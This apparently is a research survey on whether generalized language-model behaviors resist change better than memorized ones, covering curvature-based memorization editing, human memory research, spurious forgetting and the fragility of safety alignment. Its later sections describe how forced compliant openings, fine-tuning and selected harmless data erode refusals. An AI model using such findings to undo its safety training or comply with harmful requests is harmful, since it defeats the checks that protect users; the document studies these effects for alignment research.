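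Small weights don't reliably indicate that a language model has learned a general solution. *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (2026) reports that, at 14 and 38 million parameters, training sometimes produced models with smaller weights that predicted unseen text worse. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that stronger weight decay during pretraining reduced overfitting and helped models gain more from later fine-tuning. If weight decay makes solutions more general, it may do so without making them harder to change. But this result concerns new abilities, which a model could gain without losing old ones.

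Memorizing and general circuits may overlap rather than compete. In the models studied in *Reason to Rote*, the general circuits appeared to be parts of the memorizing circuits. If so, damaging a general circuit would also damage the memories that depend on it.

### How a change in the weights harms a behavior

Curvature gives a more direct account of fragility, because it applies to any small change in the weights, whatever caused it. When a model has learned a behavior well, the slopes of the loss are close to zero, which leaves the curvature term of the loss formula in the first section. Choose directions in which the curvature can be measured separately. If hᵢ is the curvature along direction i and δᵢ the distance the weights move, then

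rise in loss ≈ sum over all directions of ½hᵢδᵢ²

Doubling the shift quadruples the rise in loss.

Imagine 1,000 training examples and two directions. The *shared* direction affects 999 examples that all use one rule, with a curvature of 1 for each. The *private* direction affects only the remaining example, a memorized phone number, with a curvature of 100. If the weights move by 0.2 along both directions, then

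loss on each rule example rises by ½ × 1 × 0.2² = 0.02

loss on the phone number rises by ½ × 100 × 0.2² = 2

As the hypothesis predicts, the same shift affects the memorized phone number much more than the rule. The correct answer to each rule example becomes about 2 percent less likely, while the phone number becomes about seven times less likely.

Averaging the curvature over all 1,000 examples reverses the ranking. The shared direction averages about 1, but the private one averages only 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so it resists movement along the private direction only a tenth as strongly, even though the phone number's loss curves 100 times as sharply along that direction as along the shared one.

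Earlier work had found that the loss on a single memorized example is sharply curved. Merullo and colleagues argue that the sharp directions differ from example to example, so their curvature mostly disappears when averaged over the dataset, while the curvature from a shared mechanism adds up. They base their method on the resulting prediction that memorization should lie in directions where the loss looks flat across the whole dataset.

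### Removing the flat directions

To find those directions, Merullo and colleagues use K-FAC, the approximation to curvature that also appears in influence estimates. K-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix, and Sindlinger and colleagues note that for the usual training loss this matrix equals the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how strongly a model's predictions change as its weights move. Merullo and colleagues edit one weight matrix W at a time, in these steps:

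1. Run about 20 million tokens of ordinary text through the model. At each position, record the inputs to W and the gradients at its outputs, using a next token drawn from the model's own predictions.
2. Compute K-FAC's two matrices, A from the inputs and S from the output gradients.
3. Find the main directions (eigenvectors) of each matrix. Input direction vⱼ has strength μⱼ, and output direction uᵢ has strength λᵢ.
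4. Rewrite W as a sum of components, one for each pair of directions. The size of a component is uᵢᵀWvⱼ, and its estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ.
5. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.
6. Add the remaining components back together to form the new W.

For example, if the output strengths are 9 and 1 and the input strengths are 4 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1, which total 50. An edit that aims to keep 60 percent of the total, or 30, keeps only the first component. Because a few components often have most of the curvature, such an edit can remove much more than 40 percent of the components.

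Before editing OLMo 2 7B, Merullo and colleagues checked that these directions responded differently to memorized text and other text. At one late layer, the flattest half of the directions responded 23 percent more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26 percent more strongly to other text. They then edited two matrices in each of three late layers, keeping 60 percent of the curvature. The table gives the model's scores in percent.

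| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting passages from the training data exactly | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3% |
| Reciting famous quotations exactly | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16% |
| Arithmetic with several steps | 29.2 | 11.6 | 40% |
| Word problems in math (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% |
| Recalling facts (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% |
| The same kind of trivia with a source to read | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% |
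| Spotting invalid arguments | 54.0 | 52.0 | 96% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% |

The edit raised the average loss per token on ordinary text by about 0.18. It also suppressed recitation without fully erasing it. When the prompt was shifted, the average length of text the edited model could reproduce rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, and Merullo and colleagues expect that further training could bring back more of the recitation.

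A rival method used examples of memorized text to learn which weights to switch off. It reduced recitation of training passages to 6 percent, but the model still recited 60 percent of the quotations. The curvature edit didn't need such examples to choose directions, although Merullo and colleagues used them to choose the layers.

Curvature may not be essential to the result, however. When Merullo and colleagues discarded the weakest components of the weight matrices without measuring curvature, recitation fell to 3.0 percent for training passages and 17.5 percent for quotations. The advantage of curvature was clearer in an image classifier trained with deliberately wrong labels. The curvature edit cut the share of wrong labels the model reproduced from 81.6 to 3.5 percent and raised accuracy on new images from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. Discarding the weakest components removed as many wrong labels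 but raised accuracy to only 67.8 percent.

### What the loss of arithmetic means

Arithmetic is the standard example of a generalized behavior, so its decline counts against the hypothesis that general solutions are sturdier. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original model and correctly set up the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260.

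Merullo and colleagues consider two explanations for the loss of arithmetic ability. A model of this size may have memorized many arithmetic problems, in which case the hypothesis predicts the loss. Or it may compute the answers with precise machinery that few other tasks use. Average curvature cannot distinguish the two, because a component scores low whenever little of the sampled text depends on it. A rule for addition may cover every sum and still matter to only a tiny part of 20 million tokens of ordinary text. The same machinery might rank near the top if the sample consisted of sums. So fragility under this edit can indicate specialized machinery as well as memorization. Testing the edited model on sums of different sizes and frequencies could help, since a model that had memorized answers should lose rare sums first, while damage to shared machinery should affect common and rare sums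 alike.

Recall of the most common types of fact barely changed after the edit, but recall of rare types, such as the names of companies' CEOs, fell by as much as 78 percent. The model can't derive either kind from a general rule, so the common facts probably survived because the training data repeat them more often, which led the model to memorize them more firmly.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the idea by computing the exact curvature of each layer in small image classifiers. They added 500 images of pure noise with random labels to the training data, which the classifier could only memorize. In the first layer, keeping only about 45 of the sharpest directions preserved nearly full accuracy on real photographs and reduced accuracy on the noise to under 30 percent. In the last layer, accuracy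 on photographs and noise rose together as more directions were kept, so no cutoff could separate the two.

The separation also depended on the data used to measure curvature. When Bernstein and colleagues gave 10 percent of the photographs wrong labels, the sharpest directions across the whole network captured the true task only if they measured curvature on correctly labeled photographs. If they included the wrongly labeled ones, those directions mixed the true task with the memorized labels. A tester would then need to know which examples were memorized before using curvature to identify them.

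They also explain mathematically how useful abilities can disappear along with memories. In their linear model, d features are pure noise with a variance of 1, and the network fits them by accident. A useful feature becomes hard to separate from the noise if its variance is below

1 + √(d / (n − r))

where n is the number of examples and r the number of useful features. With 100 noise features and n − r = 400, the cutoff is 1.5. Removing the flat directions then removes the weaker useful features too. Arithmetic in OLMo may be such a case, though nobody has shown that the linear model applies to it.

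### Noise, edits and fine-tuning

The two-direction example shows why different ways of disturbing the weights can give opposite results. The table uses the same curvatures as before. The shift in the last row is larger because fine-tuning can keep pushing the weights in the same direction for many steps.

| Change to the weights | Shift along the shared direction | Shift along the private direction | Rise in loss on a rule example | Rise in loss on the phone number |
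|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Edit that targets flat directions | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning on a competing task | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Random noise tests curvature most directly. If each weight moves by a random amount with variance σ², the slopes cancel on average, and

average rise in loss ≈ ½σ² × (sum of the behavior's curvatures)

Adding noise to a model's weights tests how precisely they must be set for a behavior to work. The noise should disrupt recall of a memorized phone number if recall depends on a few directions in weight space where the loss rises sharply, but it could also disrupt a general rule that requires exact calculation.

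A targeted edit can move the weights in directions that neither noise nor training would single out. The K-FAC edit removes directions because they matter little for most text. A large drop in recitation therefore shows where the memories are, but it doesn't show that they would fade under other changes. Setting components to zero can also move the weights far from their trained values. Bernstein and colleagues point out that curvature describes only the region near those values, so the formula for small shifts may predict the damage poorly.

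Bernstein and colleagues also tried a narrower edit, removing up to nine of the directions to which the classifier's output on a single image was most sensitive. Real photographs kept their correct labels more often than noise images kept their memorized ones, which fits the idea that individual memories are fragile. But removing nine directions for one noise image lowered accuracy across the noise images to about 76 percent. These memories therefore shared some directions, so the private direction in the example is a simplification.

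In fine-tuning, the new data determine which way the weights move. If those data are unrelated to the phone number, they may not move the weights along its private direction, as Eichin and colleagues found for rarely repeated text in Pythia. The weights are more likely to move along shared directions, because a new task is likely to use them too. During pretraining, thousands of examples correct any shift that harms the rule. Fine-tuning on other data removes that correction, and the rule's high average curvature then measures how much damage a shift would do.

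## What research on human memory adds

Later learning can weaken people's earlier memories, an effect psychologists call *retroactive interference*. A fine-tuning test produces something like it in a model. *Consolidation* is the process by which a new memory becomes resistant to disruption. If it favored general knowledge over rote memories, the hypothesis would at least have a precedent in the brain.

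### Interference and consolidation

*The Psychology and Neuroscience of Forgetting* (Wixted, 2004) describes the classic experiment, from 1900. Georg Müller and Alfons Pilzecker had people study six pairs of syllables and then a second list, either 17 seconds or 6 minutes later. On a test an hour and a half later, the second list impaired memory of the first only when it had come after 17 seconds. Müller and Pilzecker concluded that the brain keeps strengthening a memory for a while after learning and that mental effort during this period disrupts the process.

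Two older observations fit their account. In the early 1880s, Théodule Ribot reported that brain damage harms recent memories more than old ones, a pattern known as Ribot's gradient. Jost's law, from 1897, states that of two equally strong associations, the older one fades more slowly.

The shape of forgetting curves also suggests that memories become more resistant over time. If they didn't, people might lose the same share of what remained in every period, so that recall falling from 80 to 40 percent in the first hour would fall to 20 percent in the next. Wixted notes that the share lost actually gets smaller over time.

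A flattening forgetting curve is weak evidence on its own that memories have become more durable, because a mixture of memories can also produce it. Suppose half of a person's memories lose 80 percent of their strength each day and the other half lose 20 percent. Average strength falls to 50 percent after one day and 34 percent after two, so the daily loss drops from 50 to 32 percent of the remaining strength, although no single memory has become more durable. The gains that Chang and colleagues measured in OLMo faded along a logarithmic curve, the form Hermann Ebbinghaus reported for people in 1885, even though OLMo's training had no consolidation stage.

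Changing the timing of the interference is a more direct test. In 1925, Skaggs had people learn nonsense syllables and then solve algebra problems at different points in an otherwise quiet six-minute interval. The problems generally impaired memory more when they came early, though not for every participant. Robinson found no effect of timing in 1920, but Robinson's participants read newspaper articles for the rest of the interval, which Wixted argues kept their minds busy throughout.

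Most later experiments used new material that competes directly with the old. In 1939, for example, Sisson had people learn a list of words and then a list of synonyms, which came either immediately afterward, midway to the test or just before it. People remembered the first list best when the synonyms came midway. Wixted suggests that the early synonyms permanently disrupted consolidation of the first list, while the late ones temporarily interfered with recall. A fine-tuning test has the same ambiguity, since new responses may block old ones that the model still stores.

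Wixted theorizes that most everyday forgetting happens because ordinary mental activity, whatever its content, disrupts memories that have not finished consolidating. This would explain why people remember more syllables after sleeping than after staying awake. It would also explain why alcohol, which hinders the formation of new memories, can improve memory for things learned just before drinking.

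Some evidence goes against Wixted's view. In two 1956 experiments with unrelated lists, interference was greater when the second list came later, and Wixted acknowledges that no theory of interference predicts this. The encyclopedia entry *Interference and Forgetting* reports that new learning still interferes long after consolidation should be over. It also reports that making an unrelated activity more intense causes little or no extra forgetting, while making it more similar to the original task has a large effect. Similarity also seems to be the more useful variable for models, since classifiers quickly forgot wrong labels that the new data contradicted.

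Nearly all of these experiments used rote material, such as nonsense syllables and word lists. If consolidation explains the results, rote memories can become more durable over time while remaining entirely rote.

### Does the gist outlast the details?

*Fuzzy-trace theory* holds that people store memories of both meaning and surface form at the same time. Liu and Brainerd (2026) explain in *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model* that a *verbatim trace* records features such as spelling and font, while a *gist trace* records meaning. After someone reads "pine", "oak" and "willow", a gist trace recording that the words were names of trees makes "maple" seem familiar, but the person can use the verbatim traces to reject it. The theory predicts that people lose access to verbatim traces sooner than gist traces.

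Sacripante, Logie and colleagues (2022) tested a related prediction in *Forgetting rates of gist and peripheral episodic details in prose recall*. Across three experiments, 232 people listened to two five-sentence stories and retold them. In one story, a father and son crash a bicycle into a tree. Remembering the crash earned a gist point, and remembering that the boy sat on the handlebars earned a detail point. The maximum was 12 points for each type.

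In the first experiment, participants retold the stories immediately, again after one, three or five days, and once more in a surprise phone call after a month. The third experiment left out the middle session, in case the extra practice had affected forgetting. In both experiments, people remembered the gist better than the details and forgot it more slowly.

Other studies have found no such difference. Sacripante and colleagues cite experiments in which the gist of a sentence was easier to remember than its wording, but both faded at the same rate. In an experiment reported in *The effect of encoding task on the forgetting of object gist*, participants named pictures of objects and later took a recognition test. They remembered gist better than detail after ten minutes and after a day, but not after a week or a month, because gist had faded rapidly in between.

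The result can also depend on whether loss is measured in points or as a percentage. If gist falls from 10 points to 8 and detail from 6 to 4, both lose two points, but gist loses 20 percent and detail 33 percent. The same problem arises in comparing two behaviors of a model that start at different levels.

Even a clear advantage for gist would give the hypothesis only limited support, because the study compares central facts about a single event with minor ones. Remembering that a bicycle hit a tree doesn't help anyone predict another crash. Remembering the details didn't require exact wording either, since participants could describe the boy's position in any words they liked. People may also remember central facts better because they rehearse them more or connect them to more of what they already know.

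### Two learning systems

Neural networks can forget far more abruptly than people. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that include a 1, such as 4 + 1, and then on sums that include a 2. Learning the second set erased the first, an effect known as *catastrophic interference*. Hardt et al., in *Decay happens*, attribute such losses to limited capacity, because a network with a fixed number of connections eventually fills up and new patterns then disrupt old ones. But a network with spare capacity can also forget if learning a new task changes the weights used for the old one.

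In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids this problem by dividing learning between a fast system and a slow one, an idea called *complementary learning systems*. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores individual experiences. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly from many of them. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus replays stored experiences, so the neocortex can learn from a mix of new and old ones without overwriting earlier learning. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* describes the fast system as learning mainly by rote and the slow one as forming a more abstract and longer-lasting understanding. The theory is the best precedent for the hypothesis because the more durable store is also the more general one.

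### Keeping what helps prediction

Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* that moving every memory into the slow system could make that system worse at generalizing. In their model, a "teacher", representing the environment, produces examples from a fixed rule plus random noise. A "notebook", representing the hippocampus, stores each example immediately. A "student", representing the neocortex, learns the rule by gradient descent as the notebook replays the examples.

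When the examples contained no noise, more replay improved both the student's memory and its predictions about new cases. With some noise, its predictions improved at first and then got worse as it began to memorize the noise. When the examples were mostly noise, any replay could make its predictions worse. Sun and colleagues therefore propose that the brain consolidates a memory only as far as doing so improves generalization, and leaves the rest in the hippocampus. After a day at a lake, a girl's neocortex might learn that fresh strawberries taste sweet, but not that her father's shirt was the same color as the strawberries.

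The theory predicts that damage to the hippocampus should spare old memories of predictable relationships but erase memories of unpredictable ones, however old the memories are. This could explain why Ribot's gradient appears in some studies of amnesia and not in others. Sun and colleagues call the match inconclusive, because nobody yet knows how to measure the predictability of the experiences in those studies.

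Fountas, Oomerjee and colleagues (2026) go further in *Why the Brain Consolidates*, where they argue that consolidation changes the memory itself by removing information that predicts nothing. They call this *predictive forgetting*. Let X be an experience, Z the memory of it and Y the outcome to predict. The quantity I(X; Z | Y) measures how much the memory reveals about the experience to someone who already knows the outcome, and I(Y; Z) measures how much it reveals about the outcome. A step that replaces Z with a new memory Z′ counts as consolidation if

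I(X; Z′ | Y) ≤ I(X; Z | Y)

I(Y; Z′) ≥ I(Y; Z) − ε

The first condition says that the new memory contains no more irrelevant detail than the old one, and the second that it loses at most a small amount, ε, of predictive information. Fountas and colleagues connect this to generalization through a result from learning theory:

gap between performance on old and new cases ≤ roughly √((I(X; Z | Y) + C) ÷ n)

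where n is the number of training examples and C measures how much the encoding system itself has absorbed from the training data.

Suppose the memory of a restaurant visit contains 10 units of information, 2 of which help predict whether the food will be good, and C is 1. The other 8 units concern things like the lighting. Discarding them reduces the sum inside the brackets from 9 to 1, which lowers the limit by two-thirds. The actual gap may shrink by less, because the formula gives only an upper limit.

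Fountas and colleagues argue that the brain can't do this filtering immediately, because during an experience it has to record details before it knows which ones will matter, so it compresses them later, during rest or sleep. In their simulations with image classifiers, this later compression made little difference when the network's internal code had fewer than 64 dimensions, because a code that small had no room for irrelevant detail. With 256 or more dimensions, compression narrowed the gap and improved accuracy on new images.

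Neither theory establishes that general memories are harder to disrupt. Fountas and colleagues expect compressed memories to survive later learning better, but their simulations measure generalization, not survival. Partial instability could also help make a memory general. *Memory instability as a gateway to generalization* discusses the possibility that a memory becomes more general by losing details tied to one situation.

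### Where the comparison breaks down

In people, too, knowledge that lasts isn't necessarily general. Many adults can still recite the alphabet decades after learning it, though no rule predicts the order of the letters and knowing that order doesn't help with any other list. Multiplication tables learned by heart can last as long.

Sun and colleagues' theory can accommodate such memories. They point out that an arbitrary fact, such as the name of a capital, can be completely reliable. Past experience then predicts future experience perfectly, so the brain should consolidate the fact fully. Their definition of generalization covers all future inputs, including repeated ones. The hypothesis about language models counts only new cases, so reciting a software license is not generalization, however reliable the text.

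Several parts of the brain theories also have no counterpart in ordinary language-model training:

- **A separate fast store.** Training writes everything into the same weights, whether it is a phone number or a rule of grammar.
- **Replay.** Pretraining has a rough equivalent, because it mixes many kinds of text, but fine-tuning on new data alone does not.
- **Stabilization over time.** The six-minute break that protected Müller and Pilzecker's first list would do nothing for a model, because its weights stay the same until training resumes. Gradient descent also doesn't spare a weight because of its age.
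- **A stopping rule for each memory.** Developers can stop training when performance on unseen text gets worse, but this applies to the whole model, not to individual memories.

A developer could add some of these features, for instance by mixing old examples into fine-tuning data. Without them, there is no reason to assume that a model's oldest or most general behaviors have gone through anything like consolidation. Even the language-model experiment by Fountas and colleagues required an extra network, which rewrote Llama 3 8B's temporary record of the text it was processing while the model's own weights stayed fixed.

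### What relearning reveals

Ebbinghaus also found a way to detect memories that a person can no longer recall. He memorized lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and measured how much less work he needed to learn them again:

savings = 1 − (effort to relearn ÷ effort to learn the first time)

If a learner needs 20 readings to learn a list of syllables and 12 to relearn it later, the savings are 40 percent. There can be savings even when the learner can't recall any of the syllables before relearning, so a response the learner can no longer give may still have left a trace.

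Language models can show a similar effect. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

To find out whether the model still stored the old facts, they retrained copies of it for one pass on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half, whose answers the retraining could not supply. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 percent in copies from the first 150 steps of training on the new people, and to 96 percent in copies from the end. Without retraining, accuracy at the end was only about 20 percent.

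Zheng and colleagues call this *spurious forgetting*. They attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", by which they mean the ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular task, not alignment with human values. (They also found that a safety-trained model's refusals could disappear and return in this way.)

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* describes the case where recall collapsed and then recovered without retraining on the old facts, and offers a mechanism for it. The first updates on new facts push the model's internal representations of all facts in the same direction, toward the new answers. The representations of the old facts keep their positions relative to each other, so the model can still tell those facts apart internally, but its outputs favor the new answers. In a small transformer, subtracting this common shift from the outputs removed the collapse entirely.

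Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, the shift interferes with recalling them too, so training partly reverses it and many of the old answers return. Smaller changes specific to each fact still build up and cause a slow, lasting loss. But if the new facts follow a pattern, the shift keeps helping the model predict them, and training never reverses it. A fine-tuning test on data with an easy pattern might therefore hide an old behavior for longer than a test on arbitrary data, even if the model has lost no more of it.

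A model's activations might help separate hidden knowledge from lost knowledge without retraining. In *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Wang (2025) treats forgetting as spurious if performance falls but the model's activations on the old task change little. Wang reports identifying the type of forgetting with 86 to 91 percent accuracy. Retraining is still the more direct check, because it shows whether the model can use the knowledge again.

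A little further training can restore a behavior, and it can also make rote memories more flexible. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on pairs of invented names, such as a person and their mother, joined by a meaningless symbol. They then fine-tuned it on half of the pairs using an ordinary question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

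For pairs left out of the fine-tuning, the average probability of the right answer to that question rose from 0.18 to 0.79 after one pass. The model could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. The table shows the results for 100 invented facts about authors, grouped by how long the model had spent memorizing them. The last two columns cover all 100 facts, including the 50 from the fine-tuning, and use questions with new wording.

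| Passes spent memorizing | Recall using the symbol | Accuracy on new wordings after fine-tuning | Average probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% | 0.08 |
| 6 | 100% | 89% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 0.62 |
| 20 | 100% | 98% | 0.69 |

The model recalled the facts perfectly after six passes, but more memorization made them easier to use in new ways. After 20 passes, fine-tuning on one fact with one question was enough for 76 percent accuracy on new wordings. Models that recall something perfectly can therefore differ in how well they have stored it, and so can models that fail to recall it.

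As with the capital of France, this generalization covers new phrasings of a stored fact but not new facts. Accuracy was also lower when the question was reversed to ask about the child, reaching only 26 percent. But the result complicates the fine-tuning test, since further training can make a memorized behavior more general while the tester is trying to find out whether it was memorized or generalized. The change can also be harmful. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model to say that 50 of the mothers abused their children, it made the same accusation against the other 50.

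A tester should therefore measure how quickly a behavior returns, as well as how much of it disappears. Suppose two models both stop answering a set of questions after fine-tuning. One recovers after 20 steps of retraining, while the other needs 1,000, as many as a similar model that never learned the answers. A test that measured only how much disappeared would give both models the same score, although the first still stores most of what it needs to answer. The comparison with a model that never learned the answers matters because some behaviors are easy to learn from scratch, and relearning those quickly is only weak evidence that anything survived.

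Fast relearning doesn't show that a behavior is general, however. Ebbinghaus learned nonsense syllables by rote and still relearned them faster than he had first learned them. To find out whether a model has recovered a rule, the tester has to retrain it on some cases and test it on others that were in neither the retraining data nor the original training data.

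## Whether alignment survives further training

Researchers who call a model's alignment shallow can mean different things. Take a model whose developers trained it to refuse requests for help with burglary. Its alignment could be shallow in any of these ways:

- **Early-token:** training changed only the first few tokens of the reply, such as "I can't help with that".
- **Reversible:** the change to the model is small, or a little further training undoes it.
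- **Narrow:** the model refuses in familiar situations but not in new ones, such as a request in an unusual format.

Any of these can occur without the others. A model could refuse a request in every language and format but stop refusing after a hundred steps of fine-tuning. A model that had only memorized refusals to particular requests might keep them through long training on chemistry, much as Pythia seems to keep some rarely repeated passages.

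A fine-tuning test measures how easily further training undoes alignment. It gives only weak evidence about whether the alignment is narrow, because inferring narrowness from fragility assumes that general behavior is sturdier, and the evidence for that is mixed. To find out whether alignment is narrow, a tester has to try the model in new situations. A tester can check whether alignment mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply without any training, by comparing the aligned model's probabilities with the base model's at each position.

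### The first few tokens

In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes a model's probabilities near the start of its replies, as Lyu, Cai and colleagues recount in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026). If something forces the reply to open with agreement, the model often goes on to comply. Even a model without safety training tends to keep refusing if its reply begins with a refusal.

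Lyu and colleagues prove a theorem about why training concentrates there. They assume that the base model gives each correct next token a probability close to 1 once a reply is under way. Formally, for any small number ε, that probability stays above 1 − ε after some position in the reply.

A token that is already nearly certain has little to teach. In ordinary fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's score is 1 minus its probability. If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.02 as the first word of a refusal, the push is 0.98. If it gives a later word 0.99, the push is 0.01. For late positions, the theorem's main step is the bound

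size of the gradient of the token probabilities < C√(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the model's scores respond to its weights. With ε = 0.005, the bound is a tenth of C. It applies at the start of training, both for fine-tuning on refusals and for a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse replies.

Real models satisfy the assumption only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but they treat values around 0.5 as high because ordinary language allows many wordings. At ε = 0.5 the bound is C, which rules out nothing. The theorem therefore explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

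They also found that protecting only the opening of a reply is not enough, because a short harmful passage inserted even many tokens into a refusal could make the rest of the reply harmful. Training the model to recover from such insertions made it more robust to them.

Alignment that affects only the first few tokens of a reply should be easy to reverse, since further training has to change only a few predictions. But a refusal that extended through the whole reply could be just as easy to reverse if little training data supported it.

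### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute reversibility to the amount of training data behind each behavior. They use *elasticity* to mean an aligned model's tendency to return toward its pretraining behavior.

Their theorem treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so better prediction means shorter code. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data and D₃ a still smaller set of new data. Let c₁ and c₂ measure how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, adjusted so that the two are comparable. If k = |D₁| ÷ |D₂| and l = |D₃| ÷ |D₂|, then

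dc₂/dl = Θ(k × dc₁/dl), and both rates are positive

The symbol Θ means "proportional to, give or take a constant factor". Adding new data worsens compression of both older datasets, but by about k times as much for the alignment data as for the other.

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness. A force of 1 newton stretches a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per centimeter by 0.001 centimeters, and one with a stiffness of 1 newton per centimeter by 1 centimeter. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness. With a trillion tokens of pretraining data and a billion of alignment data, new training that raises the loss on pretraining text by 0.001 bits per token would raise the loss on alignment text by about 1 bit per token, ignoring the constant factor.

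The comparison is misleading in one respect, because a spring moves back when the force stops, whereas a model's weights stay where they are until somebody trains it again. The theorem also doesn't account for the order of training, since it describes a model trained on all three datasets combined, each weighted in proportion to its size, while real fine-tuning comes last and usually uses only the new data. Finally, the theorem assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, and Ji and colleagues name this assumption as its main theoretical limitation.

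### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues test two effects. The first, *resistance*, is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behavior. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on general instructions, truthful answers or safe conversations, and saved a copy of the model after each third of the data. The copies then answered new prompts. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers moves it back toward the pretrained model, and training an earlier copy on a later copy's answers moves it forward.

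Backward training gave a lower loss than forward training in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on general instructions, the loss was 0.167 when training from the third copy back to the first and 0.235 from the first to the third. The gaps were often much smaller for safe conversations, and in one case the losses were 0.2320 and 0.2327. The two directions use different target texts, so some of the difference could be because earlier copies write more predictable answers.

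*Rebound* means that a more thoroughly aligned model reverts faster. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 negative ones, and measured how often the models wrote positive text. They repeated the experiment with safe and unsafe conversations. Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores dropped faster and ended up worse. The scores dropped steeply at first and then leveled off.

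Leveling off is weak evidence on its own, since most training slows down as a model fits its new data. Comparisons between models are more informative. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the score initially fell faster in the larger ones. It also fell faster in copies of TinyLlama pretrained on more data, up to 3 trillion tokens. Elasticity predicts the effect of pretraining data, although the theorem doesn't directly cover how fast a score falls.

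If Ji and colleagues are right, stability depends on the volume of data behind a behavior, whether or not the behavior generalizes. Thousands of copies of a software license would make its recitation as stable as thousands of different sums would make addition. A refusal that applied correctly to every new request would still be fragile if its training data were a tiny fraction of the total. A fine-tuning test would measure how much data supported the refusal, and a tester could easily mistake the result for evidence of whether the refusal generalizes.

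Rebound also makes the speed of decline a poor way to rank models. Suppose one model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and another refuses 80 percent, and after the same fine-tuning they refuse 50 and 60 percent. The first model started out better aligned but ended up worse. A single figure for the loss doesn't show this, so a tester needs to measure alignment before, during and after fine-tuning.

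### Which examples undo alignment

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used elasticity to predict which harmless examples damage alignment most. They reasoned that an example has a large gradient when the aligned model's answer differs a lot from the target, so training on it may reverse what alignment changed.

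The researchers selected three sets of 3,000 examples from 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers: those with the largest gradients, examples with gradients near the median, and a random sample. They fine-tuned two aligned models on each set with identical settings. The table shows the percentage of harmful test requests that succeeded afterward.

| Fine-tuning examples | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
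|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Near the median gradient | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Random | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Largest gradients | 18.4 | 15.1 |

The last three rows used the same amount of training and the same data source, yet the damage varied by a factor of three. As with data removal, the result depends on which examples the tester chooses. Training on the examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety even better, but lowered performance on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

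It is less clear whether the models were returning to their pretraining behavior. Training on large-gradient examples left both models closer to their pretrained versions than training on the other sets did. But Llama stayed much closer to its aligned version than to its pretrained one throughout. Even after training on the most damaging examples, its distance from the aligned model was 0.14 and its distance from the pretrained model was 0.51, on a measure of the difference between two models' predictions.

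Bach and colleagues also checked whether these gradients pointed from the aligned weights back toward the pretrained ones. In parts of the last layer they did so slightly more than other gradients (in one case, a similarity of 0.119 against 0.104), but in the middle layers there was no difference. Many of the examples with large gradients had very short answers, such as a category label, where the aligned model would write a paragraph. Some of the damage may therefore come from forcing a change of format and have no special connection to pretraining.

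### How little information adaptation takes

The *superficial alignment hypothesis*, proposed in 2023, holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it mainly which format to use. "Alignment" here means adapting a model to a task, whether or not the task involves safety. The hypothesis was hard to test because nobody had defined terms such as "knowledge" precisely.

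Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace those terms with a length. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ,

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

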